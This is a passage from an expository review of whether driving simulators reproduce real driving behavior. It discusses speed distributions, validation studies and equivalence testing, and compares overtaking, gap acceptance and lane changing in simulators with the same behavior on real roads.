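In the first simulator, a 6 percent error in the mean multiplies the share of drivers above 90 km/h by two and a half, and the share above 100 km/h by about five. Few drivers are far from the average, so a small shift in the whole distribution of speeds pushes many more of them past a high threshold. The second simulator would pass any test of average speed, yet it exaggerates the number of drivers above 100 km/h about eightfold. By Gemou's standard, a simulator in which everyone drove 15 percent too fast would need no correction, but on this road it would put 59 percent of drivers above 90 km/h.

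Higuera de Frutos and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in a real simulator. They used a laser to measure 939 speeds on six curves of a rural road near Madrid. They then asked 34 volunteers to drive a copy of the road in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*, using three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They left out two volunteers with extreme results.

The median speed, which half the drivers exceed, averaged less than 1 km/h higher in the simulator than on the road. But speeds were more spread out in the simulator. The 85th percentile, which only the fastest 15 percent exceed, was 8 km/h higher than on the road, and the 15th percentile was about 5 km/h lower. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the percentiles from the two settings, but each comparison used only six values per setting, and speeds varied widely from curve to curve.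 When they compared the spread on each curve separately, it was significantly greater in the simulator on five of the six curves.

Philips and Morton also report that speeds varied more in simulators than on the road, and conclude that simulators estimate the mean better than the rest of the distribution. They suggest that drivers have more trouble controlling their speed in a simulator because they get weaker cues about it. If that is right, some of the fastest simulator drivers may not have chosen to take a risk.

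The tightest of the six Spanish curves shows that the spread of speeds matters as well as the mean. Real drivers averaged 74.7 km/h with a standard deviation of 8.5, and simulator drivers averaged 77.7 km/h with a standard deviation of 19.6. If both sets of speeds are normally distributed, about 4 percent of real drivers and 26 percent of simulator drivers exceed 90 km/h. Subtracting 3 km/h from every simulated speed corrects the mean but still leaves about 22 percent of simulator drivers above 90 km/h.

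A supporter of calibration can correct the spread as well, by pulling each simulated speed toward the average. On this curve, the rule would be

R = 74.7 + 0.43 (S − 77.7)

where S is a driver's speed in the simulator and R is the estimated speed on the road. The factor of 0.43 is the real standard deviation divided by the simulated one. Someone who does 113 km/h in the simulator would then count as doing 90 on the road, and the estimated share above 90 would be correct.

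But that rule uses the real speeds on the same curve, so an engineer learns nothing new from it. It would be useful only if it also worked on other curves, and the ratio of simulated to real spread varies too much for that. The simulated standard deviation was 2.3 times the real one on the tightest curve but only 1.2 times on the widest. A rule of the same form, fitted to the widest curve and applied to the tightest, would still predict that 23 percent of drivers exceed 90 km/h.

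Researchers could avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution by calibrating the rate of risky acts directly. They would count how many people exceed 90 km/h in each setting and calculate a correction from the two counts. This requires much larger samples than a comparison of averages. Only about five of the 32 simulator drivers on each Spanish curve were above the 85th percentile. If one driver in 100 does something dangerous, researchers would need about 1,000 drivers in each setting to observe about ten cases per setting.

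## Third position: each simulator and each measure must be tested separately

Researchers who take the third position assume neither relative nor absolute validity in advance. They hold that a simulator can be valid only for a particular measure, task and kind of driver, and that only a comparison with real driving can establish this validity. Blaauw's simulator, for example, matched real driving better for speed than for lane-keeping.

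For their *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne, Beanland and Salmon collected 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on real roads. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. These results are worse than those Knapper and colleagues compiled for speed, perhaps because the review also covered measures such as lane position and driving errors. The proportions are rough, since the review found that researchers often report their simulated roads and statistics poorly. But they suggest that researchers cannot assume an untested simulator will get even the direction of an effect right.

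### Different measures in the same experiment

Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, tested the effects of dronabinol, a medicinal form of the main active compound in cannabis, on 24 drivers. Each driver took a placebo, a 10 mg dose and a 20 mg dose on separate days, without knowing which was which. They drove a real car on a motorway and then a fixed-base simulator.

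In one task, the researchers measured weaving, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position. In the other, drivers followed a car that kept slowing down and speeding up. Coherence measures how closely the pattern of their speed changes matched the lead car's, with 1 as a perfect match. Gain measures how strongly they reacted, with values above 1 meaning that they overreacted. Delay is the time they took to respond. These are the averages:

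| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving (cm) | Road | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Weaving (cm) | Simulator | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Coherence | Road | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Coherence | Simulator | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gain | Road | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Gain | Simulator | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Delay (seconds) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay (seconds) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

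Weaving in the simulator closely matched weaving on the road. At each dose the two averages were within 1.3 cm of each other, and drivers weaved more in both settings as the dose rose. Coherence was also similar, but the other two car-following measures did not match. Drivers overreacted to the lead car by 19 to 30 percent on the road but hardly overreacted in the simulator. They also responded sooner in the simulator at every dose. Their delay grew steadily with the dose in the simulator, while on the road it was longest after 10 mg. Veldstra and colleagues concluded that the drug's effects on weaving were comparable in the two settings but its effects on car following were not.

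Other differences between the two drives may explain part of the mismatch. The real lead car drove at about 100 km/h and took 50 seconds per cycle of slowing down and speeding up, while the simulated one drove at 60 to 80 km/h with cycles of 20 to 40 seconds. The simulator drive also always came second, when the drug had had longer to wear off. Still, anyone who had checked this simulator only for weaving and then used it to study car following would have reported the wrong reaction times.

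Even for weaving, the good result may not apply to other simulators. Veldstra and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Volkerts and colleagues on the after-effects of sleeping pills. The pills affected weaving on the road but showed no such effect on lane-tracking in the simulator, possibly because the simulated road was more demanding. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports that truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in a simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road.

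### Why fidelity is a poor guide

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon looked at whether fidelity could explain why some simulators had failed validation, but taking fidelity into account made the pattern harder to understand. This suggests that more realistic equipment doesn't always produce more realistic behavior, so researchers can't judge a simulator by its specifications and skip comparing it with real driving.

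In the Daimler study, Klüver and colleagues had people follow a car at 90 km/h on a real or simulated motorway while tuning a radio, calling a contact or entering an address. The table shows how much each simulator's results differed from those on the road, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as age and gender.

| Simulator | Weaving | Variation in following distance (in seconds) | Time to finish the task |
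|---|---|---|---|
| Moving base, car placed across the rail | −10% | +53% | +11% |
| Moving base, car placed along the rail | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Fixed base, full-size car, 220-degree screen | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Fixed base, full-size car, 82-degree screen | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Fixed base, dashboard only, 83-degree screens | +36% | +83% | +21% |

Motion helped. Weaving in the moving-base simulators was within about 10 percent of weaving on the road, and Klüver and colleagues judged that these simulators could partly replace road studies even for absolute values. But the same simulators overestimated the variation in following distance by about half. Turning the car 90 degrees inside the dome changed an underestimate of weaving into an overestimate. Among the fixed-base simulators, the bare dashboard did slightly better on weaving and following distance than the full-size car with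 a similar field of view.

Other tests make it hard to conclude that a simulator needs motion. In the project that Philips and Morton describe, the U.S. Department of Transportation compared simulated speeds with real ones and found no consistent effect of motion. In the cannabis study, weaving in the fixed-base simulator was within 6 percent of weaving on the road, a closer match than in any of Daimler's simulators. However, drivers in that study could keep their eyes on the road, while Daimler's had to look away to operate the radio or phone. Drivers may depend more on feeling the car move when they are not watching the road.

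Fidelity also depends on the task. The Department of Transportation gives the example of a simulator that displays road signs very accurately but does not let drivers look ahead into a 90-degree turn. It has high fidelity for a study of sign reading and low fidelity for a study of turning. Himmels and colleagues describe a German experiment with three kinds of display, in which the display significantly affected how drivers approached a speed limit sign but not how they approached a stop sign, apparently because they did not need to read the stop sign to know to brake.

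Supporters of the first position can also find encouragement in the Daimler study. Klüver and colleagues concluded that all five simulators had relative validity for all three measures. The tasks that disrupted driving most on the road also did so in the simulators, and by similar proportions. (The researchers analyzed logarithms, so the agreement was in ratios, as in S = cR.)

But in the fixed-base simulators, older participants weaved more than younger ones, and older women weaved most. Age and gender made little difference on the road or in the moving-base simulators. A researcher could therefore have used a fixed-base simulator to identify the most distracting task, but would have been misled about which drivers were most distracted.

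### Ranking conditions and ranking people

Most validation studies test whether a simulator ranks conditions correctly, such as driving with and without a phone call. An assessor deciding who is fit to drive needs it to rank drivers correctly, and a simulator may do one without the other. Suppose three drivers do 70, 80 and 90 km/h on a real road and 90, 80 and 70 km/h in a simulator, and a painted line slows each of them by 5 km/h in both. The simulator measures the effect of the line correctly but ranks the drivers in reverse order.

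Some simulators rank people fairly well. Ouimet, Bédard and Bergeron (2002), in *Using driving simulation to predict road speed choice by young male drivers*, measured how fast 19-year-old men drove at a site on a real road. Their road speeds had a correlation of 0.68 with their speeds at a site in the simulator, but only 0.44 with their answers to a questionnaire about risky driving. The questionnaire explained 20 percent of the variation in road speed, and adding the simulator speed explained another 36 percent. The study had only about 20 men, so the true correlation between simulator and road speeds could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

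Other simulators rank groups well but individuals badly. Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, tested 42 younger drivers (average age 35) and 37 older drivers (average age 77). Each took up to four simulator drives, and 62 of them also drove an 18-mile route on real roads. A driving instructor who had not seen the simulator results counted their errors from video.

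The older drivers were significantly worse at changing lanes, keeping their lane and controlling their speed in the simulator and on the road. Neither setting showed a significant age difference in stopping or turning. The age comparison therefore had the same result in both settings for all five skills. But individuals' scores in the two settings were only weakly related. The correlations were 0.37 for lane-keeping, 0.36 for lane changes, 0.22 for turning, 0.16 for speed control and 0.13 for stopping. For overall performance the correlation was 0.44.

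Even the correlation of 0.16 for speed control probably overstates how well the simulator predicts an individual's speed control on the road. Older drivers did worse in both settings, so the scores would be correlated even if the simulator could not distinguish one older driver from another. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the age difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14. Within an age group, the simulator score apparently barely predicted who would control their speed badly on the road.

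Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, found even less agreement. Thirty people drove two simulators, one with a full-size car and the other on a desktop, and took a road test with an experienced driving assessor. Their overall scores in the two simulators correlated at 0.63, but the correlation with errors on the road was only 0.11 for the full-size simulator and 0.05 for the desktop one. The eleven drivers who made faults dangerous enough to fail the Irish driving test did not score significantly worse than the others in either simulator.

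The comparison was harsh because the simulators recorded measures such as reaction time and steering, while the assessor counted faults such as poor use of mirrors. Still, the study shows that two simulators can agree with each other and both fail to predict on-road driving. Groeger and Murphy also found that people who did well at one simulated task, such as changing lanes, often did no better than others at the next. Only about 15 percent of the correlations between tasks were statistically significant. If driving consists of many separate skills, showing that a simulator measures one of them correctly provides little evidence that it measures the rest correctly.

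### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Many claims of validity rest on a statistical mistake. *Establishing driving simulator validity* (Himmels, Weigl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the methods of validation studies and found that most had judged a simulator valid because its results did not differ significantly from those on the road.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. If it is below 0.05, researchers usually reject the assumption. If it is higher, they have failed to show a difference, but there may still be one.

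Suppose 20 people drive on a road and 20 others drive in a simulator. Speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h in both groups, and the simulator group is 5 km/h faster on average. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to another, is

10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.16 km/h

The observed difference is 1.58 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 and is not significant by the usual rule. This does not show that the simulator has absolute validity, because the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1.4 to 11.4 km/h. The simulator might be accurate, or it might make people drive 11 km/h too fast.

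A simulator is also more likely to pass this kind of test when the study is small. If a simulator really raises speeds by 5 km/h, an experiment of this size will find a significant difference only about a third of the time, and the simulator will pass the rest of the time. With 200 people in each group, the same simulator would almost certainly fail.

The cannabis study has a similar weakness. Veldstra and colleagues were aware of the problem, and required an effect size close to zero as well as a non-significant result before they claimed absolute validity. But their conclusions about the drug's effects are hard to reconcile. They judged its effects on weaving comparable on the road and in the simulator, but not its effects on delay. Yet for each measure, the drug's effects did not differ significantly between the two settings, and one dose had a significant effect in only one of them.

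The sample was too small to settle either question. The 20 mg dose increased weaving by 2.5 cm on the road (95 percent interval about 1.1 to 3.8 cm, calculated from the published test results) and by 3.0 cm in the simulator (about 0.2 to 5.8 cm, calculated the same way). Despite the similar estimates, the true effect in the simulator could be a small fraction of the effect on the road or more than twice as large. Judging by the reported statistics, only 11 of the 24 drivers had complete data for delay.

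### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that the simulator and the road differ by too much, and needs good data to reject that assumption.

First, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The researcher must do this before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise they could pick a margin wide enough for the simulator to pass. *Equivalence test*, an encyclopedia article, describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. If the margin is 5 km/h, the researcher runs one to check whether the data rule out a simulator that is at least 5 km/h too fast, and the other to check whether they rule out one that is at least 5 km/h too slow. If both results are significant at the 5 percent level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference is within the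 margin. Equivalently, the simulator passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5 km/h.

The next table applies both kinds of test to three invented experiments, all with a standard deviation of 10 km/h.

| Drivers per setting | Observed difference | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence within 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 km/h | −0.3 to 10.3 | No significant difference | Not shown |
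| 20 | 0 km/h | −5.3 to 5.3 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 200 | 2 km/h | 0.4 to 3.6 | Significant difference | Shown |

In the second experiment, the simulator fails even though the averages are identical, because 20 drivers per setting are too few to rule out an error of 5 km/h. In the third, the simulator differs measurably from the road but is close enough for the purpose. Using an ordinary test, a careless researcher would have accepted the first simulator and rejected the third.

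Researchers would need about 70 drivers in each setting to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 5 km/h, even if the simulator were perfectly accurate on average. They would need fewer if the same people drove in both settings. About 25 people would be enough if speeds in the two settings were as closely related as in the study by Ouimet and colleagues.

Researchers can test relative validity in the same way, by asking whether an effect in the simulator is close enough to the effect on the road, but the margin usually has to be much smaller. The Monash rumble lines slowed real drivers by only about 1 km/h, so with a margin of 5 km/h, even a simulator in which the lines had no effect on speed would count as equivalent. A margin of 0.5 km/h would make more sense, but the required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin a tenth as wide requires a hundred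 times as many drivers, other things being equal.

Himmels, Weigl and colleagues also recommend Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of "no difference" means that the data are 10 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. Its value depends on how large a difference the alternative predicts, so the researcher still has to decide what size of difference is plausible.

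The equivalence tests in the cannabis study compare the drug's effect on weaving with alcohol's, to judge whether the impairment is large enough to matter. They do not test whether the simulator is equivalent to the road.

### Does every task need a road test?

One objection to the third position is that it makes simulators pointless. Knapper and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, researchers should validate each task separately for each simulator, but add that doing so would remove most of the reasons for using one, such as lower cost and greater safety. A researcher who has already measured an effect on the road has little need to measure it again in a simulator.

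Testing is expensive, but that is no reason to trust an untested simulator. The objection is also weakened because researchers can use one road test to support many simulator experiments. For example, a carmaker that regularly uses the same simulator to compare dashboard displays could test a few representative displays on the road and then rely on the simulator for similar ones.

Himmels and colleagues recommend something similar in their work on a common understanding of validity, advising researchers to identify a simulator's typical uses and validate it for those. They also want the field to borrow from aviation and spaceflight. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes criteria for qualifying flight simulators, and a NASA standard for simulations distinguishes validation from credibility, the confidence that a result deserves. Driving research has no equivalent standard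 specifying what equipment each kind of study needs.

They illustrate the approach with a study at BMW that compared people's responses to a partly automated driving system in a high-fidelity simulator and in a real car on a country road. The researchers considered the simulator results trustworthy for that setup, but the results seemed to depend on the quality of the motion system. They were therefore unsure whether a simpler simulator would give the same results, or whether the findings would apply to other levels of automation.

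How much of this uncertainty is acceptable depends on the stakes. A designer choosing between two radio layouts can reasonably rely on a simulator validated for a similar task, since a wrong choice will probably do little harm. An authority that wants to revoke licenses based on simulator scores needs direct evidence that those scores identify unsafe drivers.

A road test with volunteers may be impossible for dangerous behavior. Researchers cannot, for example, ask people to overtake into oncoming traffic in an instrumented car. But they can film drivers who do so on their own and compare the gaps those drivers accept with the gaps people accept in a simulator.

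## Overtaking and gap acceptance: do people take more risk in a simulator?

In at least two studies, researchers filmed drivers overtaking on two-lane roads and compared them with people overtaking in a simulator. The simulator drivers left themselves much less time to get back into lane in one study, but took about the same risk as drivers on the road in the other. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from the traffic the researchers programmed into the simulators.

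### Two studies of overtaking

*Passing behavior on two-lane roads in a real and in a simulated environment* (Llorca and Farah, 2016) compared overtaking on Spanish roads with overtaking in an Israeli simulator. The Spanish data cover 781 completed maneuvers on ten stretches of road. Researchers filmed the maneuvers from an 11-meter platform parked beside the road, and from an instrumented car and truck that other drivers overtook. The simulator data came from an earlier experiment in which 100 drivers overtook 487 times. The low-cost, fixed-base simulator projected the road onto a wall and filled only 60 degrees of the driver's view.

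Karimi, Bassani and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation into passing behavior at passing zones*, filmed 71 overtaking maneuvers with a drone on a highway in Iran, then rebuilt that road in a fixed-base simulator in Turin. They recruited 36 Italians and 18 Iranians, two of whom did not finish. Participants overtook 373 times, but the researchers used only the 88 maneuvers in the two passing zones the drone had filmed, so that the bends and the view ahead were the same in both settings.

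These are the average results, with Llorca and Farah's limited to drivers overtaking a car:

| Measure | Spanish roads | Israeli simulator | Iranian road | Turin simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent overtaking (seconds) | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Speed difference from the slower vehicle (km/h) | 20.6 | 33.3 | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Time left before meeting the next oncoming vehicle (seconds) | 9.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.5 |

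The time in the last row starts when the driver is back in lane. Llorca and Farah call it the safety margin, and Karimi and colleagues call it time to collision. The speed differences are less comparable because Llorca and Farah averaged them over the whole maneuver, while Karimi and colleagues measured them at the start of the passing zone.

Drivers in the Israeli simulator took more risk with oncoming traffic than drivers in Spain, with about a third of the safety margin, but they were more cautious around the car they were overtaking. When they pulled out, they were already going 19.2 km/h faster than the car ahead, compared with 5.7 km/h in Spain. (These figures come from the study's table. A sentence in its text reverses the difference.) Overtaking still took only half a second less than in Spain, because they pulled out 14.3 meters behind the car instead of 9.8 and moved back in 36.5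 meters ahead of it instead of 23.7.

Llorca and Farah also found a lower critical gap in the simulator, estimated from the point where the curves for accepted and rejected gaps cross, but the evidence for this is weaker. Short accepted gaps were more common in the simulator, but only the distribution of rejected gaps differed significantly between the settings (p = 0.08 for accepted gaps). The crossing point also depends on which gaps are available in the traffic, so it can shift even if drivers are no bolder.

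The simulator did not reproduce the difference between overtaking a car and overtaking a truck either. In Spain, overtaking a truck took 2.2 seconds longer than overtaking a car and left drivers with a margin 1.8 seconds smaller. In the simulator, it took only 0.6 seconds longer, and the margin was 0.6 seconds larger. The larger margin in the simulator could be due to chance, but judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the smaller margin in Spain probably was not. A researcher who relied on the simulator for comparisons would have missed the extra risk of overtaking a truck.

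Karimi and colleagues found almost no difference in time to collision between the simulator and the road. Drivers took longer to overtake in the simulator, but after adding 2.41 seconds to every on-road duration, the two distributions no longer differed significantly (p = 0.90). This is the pattern S = R + a, in which simulator and road values differ by a constant.

Accepted gaps averaged 64.2 seconds in the Turin simulator and 46.0 on the road, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). This suggests that people were more cautious in the simulator, but the road average is probably too low. Each drone flight recorded only 15 to 20 minutes of traffic, and the researchers note that it missed some long gaps at the beginning or end of a video.

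### How scripted traffic can make drivers look reckless

The Israeli experiment used gaps in oncoming traffic of 5 to 25 seconds in half the scenarios and 9 to 31 seconds in the other half. It left out longer gaps partly because time with each participant was limited. Drivers on real roads sometimes get much longer gaps and return to their lane with plenty of time to spare, so leaving those gaps out lowers the experiment's average safety margin.

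Suppose a driver needs 7 seconds to overtake and accepts any gap of at least 10 seconds. On a real road, the gaps are 6, 12, 16 and 40 seconds. The driver takes the last three and has 5, 9 and 33 seconds left, an average of about 16. If a simulator leaves out gaps above 25 seconds, the driver takes only the 12- and 16-second gaps, and the average falls to 7. The average margin is less than half as large in the simulator, although the driver followed the same rule in both settings.

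Karimi and colleagues did not cut off the gaps in oncoming traffic. They fitted curves to the intervals between vehicles on the Iranian road and drew the simulated intervals from those curves. Their drivers consequently had much more room. After meeting one oncoming vehicle, they waited an average of 9.5 seconds before pulling out, and they met the next vehicle 21.3 seconds after that. The average time between the two meetings was therefore about 31 seconds, as long as the longest gap in the Israeli simulator. (The accepted gap of 64.2 seconds is longer because it seems to measure the interval between oncoming vehicles as they pass a fixed point. A driver heading toward them gets through it about twice as fast.)

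Karimi and colleagues limited the gaps between vehicles in the driver's own lane to 20 seconds. They think overtaking took longer in their simulator because drivers did not have enough open road to reach the speed they wanted before they caught up with the next vehicle. If so, the traffic script made these drivers look slow, unlike the script in the Israeli experiment, which made drivers look reckless.

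The simulator's lack of long gaps cannot explain everything Llorca and Farah found. Among maneuvers with a safety margin under 10 seconds, which very long gaps hardly affect, the margins were still clearly smaller in the simulator. Where the two distributions differed most, the share of drivers below that margin was about 52 percentage points higher in the simulator. Llorca and Farah had also removed from the Spanish data any gaps outside the simulator's range before comparing critical gaps.

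The short gaps in the script may have contributed, since Llorca and Farah suggest that drivers who face a string of very short gaps might accept a shorter one than they otherwise would. Waiting can have a similar effect. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) treats waiting time as an influence on the critical gap and finds that the number of gaps a driver has rejected is a reasonable substitute for waiting time. Drivers in the Israeli simulator had been stuck behind a slower car for an average of 81.5 seconds when a gap came up, compared with 62.4 seconds in Spain, so some of them may have lost patience.

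The best evidence that traffic changes people's willingness to take a gap comes from *Headway distribution effect on gap-acceptance behavior at roundabouts* (Rossi, Gastaldi and Meneguzzer, 2018), which used a simulator at the University of Padua to reproduce a four-way roundabout in northern Italy. The researchers compared critical gaps in the simulator with those at the real roundabout and judged the simulator valid. They then varied the spacing of the circulating vehicles and found that it strongly affected the critical gap. Participants faced no physical danger under any of the spacings, so a lack of danger cannot explain these differences.

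Researchers therefore cannot treat the critical gap as a fixed trait of the driver. If the spacing of simulated traffic differs from that of real traffic, drivers may accept different gaps even if the simulator is otherwise perfect. The result comes from roundabouts, however, and the effect on overtaking could be larger or smaller.

### Other differences between the studies

Drivers in the Israeli simulator could always see the next oncoming vehicle, whereas hills and bends often hide it on real roads. Drivers who can see the oncoming car can time the maneuver closely, but at a blind bend they have to allow for a car that may not be there. Llorca and Farah excluded Spanish gaps in which the oncoming vehicle was hidden from their analysis of gap acceptance, and they recommend limiting the view in future simulator experiments. Karimi and colleagues avoided the problem by reproducing the real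 road's sight lines.

The drivers also differed. Those in the Israeli simulator averaged 33 years old, and the Spanish drivers about 41, according to estimates by an observer in the instrumented vehicle. Younger drivers may accept smaller gaps, and driving habits may differ between Spain and Israel. Karimi and colleagues found no significant differences between Iranians and Italians in their simulator, or between Italians younger and older than 45. This is some evidence that age and nationality matter little, but each of the three groups supplied only 25 to 32 maneuvers, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

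The equipment may matter too. The Turin simulator had side mirrors and a view of about 130 degrees, more than twice that of the Israeli one. Llorca and Farah had expected limited screen resolution to make oncoming vehicles harder to detect. If drivers in their simulator noticed an oncoming car late or misjudged its distance, they could have left a small margin without choosing to take a risk.

Llorca and Farah suggest that drivers took more risk because they were in no real danger, but drivers in the Turin simulator were in no danger either. The absence of danger therefore cannot by itself produce margins as small as those in the Israeli simulator. But it may make people bolder in heavy traffic or when the simulator gives them a poor view.

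### How much of the extra risk is real

The 6-second difference in average safety margin between drivers in Spain and those in the Israeli simulator is a poor measure of how much more risk people take in simulators. Some of the difference comes from the missing long gaps, and the study cannot separate the rest from the effects of waiting, age, country and equipment. The smaller margins in tight maneuvers are more convincing evidence of extra risk-taking, but most of the same alternative explanations apply.

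The Turin results make a 6-second reduction in time to collision unlikely in a better-matched simulator, but they do not rule out a smaller one, such as 4 seconds. Average time to collision was 1.0 second shorter in the simulator than on the Iranian road. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.1 seconds shorter to 3.0 seconds longer. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every maneuver as independent even though some people overtook more than once.

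The road data are also incomplete because the drone could not always record a whole maneuver. Karimi and colleagues therefore calculated the road averages from different sets of drivers. On the road, drivers met the next oncoming vehicle an average of 26.2 seconds after pulling out, and overtaking took 7.7 seconds. That should have left 18.5 seconds, but the recorded average time to collision was 12.6. In the simulator, where every average covers the same 88 maneuvers, the same subtraction gives 11.2 seconds, close to the recorded 11.5. Of the three road averages, time to collision is probably the most reliable because it covers 68 of the 71 maneuvers, while the 26.2-second average covers only 43.

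A more basic limitation is that the Iranian road was quiet. Even at the busiest times, only 332 vehicles an hour came the other way. Drivers who can wait for a long gap need not show the shortest one they would accept, and Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently in heavier traffic. When they looked separately at maneuvers with a time to collision of 3 seconds or less, they found no significant difference between the simulator and the road in how much of the available time drivers used for overtaking. But the p-value was 0.083, which is not strong evidence that the two settings were the same.

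People may accept less room in a simulator when traffic is heavy and gaps are short, but these studies do not settle the question. Testing it would require equally heavy traffic and the same view ahead in the simulator and on the real road, with drivers of similar ages from the same country. Karimi and colleagues note that researchers still need to validate simulators for illegal overtaking, since their comparison covered only zones where overtaking is allowed.

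### Gaps at junctions and roundabouts

Matching simulated traffic to real traffic is easier at a junction, where a driver waits in one place and chooses among the gaps that go by. For *Comparative analysis of random utility models and fuzzy logic models for representing gap-acceptance behavior* (Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues, 2012), the Padua researchers filmed a three-way junction near Venice during the morning rush hour, then had simulated vehicles arrive in the recorded sequence. The 39 participants, with an average age of 27, repeatedly turned right from the minor road. They made 4,384 decisions about whether to go, and went 1,914 times.

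The researchers also gave the drivers a questionnaire about their driving style, which would be impossible with strangers filmed from the roadside. They used the answers to estimate the probability P that a driver accepts a gap of t seconds:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−u), where u = −7.55 + 1.81t + 0.59G + 0.78H − 1.16A

G is 1 for men and 0 for women. H and A are the driver's scores for angry and anxious driving on a six-level scale. The driver is equally likely to go or wait when u = 0, so solving that equation for t gives one version of the critical gap. This gap is about 4.3 seconds for a man with the average scores of the men in the study and 4.9 seconds for a woman with the women's average scores. Each extra point for anxiety lengthens the gap by about 0.6 seconds, and each extra point for anger shortens it by about 0.4 seconds.

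The difference between men and women is uncertain because only eight drivers were women. But according to the formula, if the volunteers in a simulator are calmer or more anxious than ordinary drivers, their average critical gap may differ from the average on the road by several tenths of a second, even if each of them behaves exactly as they would in a real car.

Comparisons with real junctions have generally supported the validity of the Padua simulators. In *Gap-acceptance behavior at a priority intersection*, Rossi, Gastaldi and Meneguzzer (2011) estimated mean critical gaps for right turns from a minor road and concluded that the simulator could represent drivers' behavior at intersections. In *Gap-acceptance behavior at roundabouts*, Rossi, Meneguzzer and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference between mean critical gaps in a simulator and at a three-way roundabout in the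 Veneto region.

The approach also seems to work for cyclists. In *Validation of a bicycle simulator for cyclist-vehicle interaction analysis*, Orsini, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) had 64 people ride a bicycle simulator through a copy of a roundabout and a T-junction in Padua. They compared the results with an eight-hour video survey of the real streets and reported absolute validity for measures that included accepted gaps, approach speeds and cyclists' paths.

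These studies count against the idea that people generally take more risk in a simulator. They would be stronger evidence if the researchers had used equivalence tests. As with average speeds, average critical gaps could match even if the number of people who take very short gaps differs.

### Changing lanes in a weaving section

Simulator traffic can also make drivers look too cautious. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied lane changes in *Validation of lane-changing behaviour in a weaving section using a driving simulator*. A weaving section is a stretch of expressway where an on-ramp is soon followed by an off-ramp, so vehicles joining and leaving have to cross paths. They used three drones to film a 400-meter section near the airport in Changsha, China, for 25 minutes, and recorded 1,660 lane changes. They then rebuilt the section in a fixed-base simulator in Turin, where 26 Italians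 and 16 Chinese drivers made 399 lane changes.

For each lane change, the researchers measured the gap to the vehicle ahead and to the vehicle behind in the new lane. They also calculated a generalized time to collision, which extends the usual measure to vehicles that approach each other at an angle. These are the averages in seconds:

| Measure | Real road | Simulator, Italian drivers | Simulator, Chinese drivers |
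|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap to the vehicle ahead | 3.4 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Accepted gap to the vehicle behind | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Generalized time to collision | 19.4 | 28.2 | 21.9 |

Drivers in the simulator seem to have left much more room, especially behind them. But Mao and colleagues had programmed the simulated vehicles to enter the section 2 to 8 seconds apart, and they acknowledge that leaving out shorter intervals may have increased the accepted gaps. They also had difficulty keeping the simulated traffic continuous farther along the section. Some accepted gaps were longer than 150 seconds, so the driver had almost no traffic near them in the new lane. A few gaps that long can raise an average considerably without being evidence of careful driving.

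The results also depended on why drivers changed lanes. When they had to move right to reach their exit, the gaps they accepted to the vehicle ahead did not differ significantly between simulator and road. When the lane change was optional, simulator drivers accepted larger gaps ahead than drivers on the road. Mao and colleagues suggest that participants did not bother with an optional lane change if it would take too long. Drivers on the road may have more reason to accept a smaller gap, because passing slower traffic saves them time.

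Some simulated lane changes were more dangerous than one would expect from the averages, because drivers sometimes began to move over while another vehicle was still beside them. Mao and colleagues think the drivers had trouble judging distances in the simulator's mirrors and could not check their blind spots properly. If so, these drivers did not knowingly take a risk, and the same poor view may have led others to wait for unnecessarily large gaps.

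The reported matches in time to collision are uncertain because they depend on the sample size and significance threshold that Mao and colleagues chose. They took 30 readings per second on the road, which gave them hundreds of thousands, and tested samples of 300. This avoids treating trivial differences as important, but a different sample size could have changed the result. They also used a threshold of p < 0.01. For optional lane changes, they therefore counted the Italian drivers' time to collision as similar to that on the road, although the p-value of 0.029 would have counted as a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

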